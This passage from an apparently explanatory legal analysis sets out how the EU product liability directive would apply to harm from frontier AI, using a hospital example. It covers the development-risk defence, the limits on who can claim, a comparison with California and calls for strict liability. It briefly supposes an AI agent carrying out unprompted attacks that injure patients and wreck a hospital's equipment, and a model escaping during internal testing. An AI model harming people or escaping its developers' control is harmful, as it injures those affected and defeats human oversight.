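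The developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier AI, though member states may remove it for some products. The defence would probably fail in the hospital case, because a developer that planned a test for unprompted attacks evidently knew how to look for them.

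#### The losses it leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, but not for damage to property used only for professional purposes.

In the hospital example, the patients' injuries came to $300 million and the damage to the hospital group's equipment and data came to $2 billion. The directive would cover only the patients' injuries, which are 13% of the total. The hospital group would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of negligence. In California it would also have to prove negligence, or a product defect, but it could bring the same kinds of claims as the patients for its ruined equipment. American courts can add punitive damages in serious cases, and plaintiffs generally get more documents through American discovery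 than they would in European courts.

The directive does not cover a model that never reached the market, so people harmed by a model that escaped during internal testing would again have to use national law. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Like the American state laws, it does not require developers to carry insurance.

Some European politicians and lawyers want to fill the gap that the withdrawn directive left. Axel Voss, the German member who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, opposed the withdrawal. In a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, the law professor Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems instead of rules that make negligence easier to prove. Such a law would help the Lyon hospital group only if it covered business losses and treated a general-purpose agent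 as high-risk.
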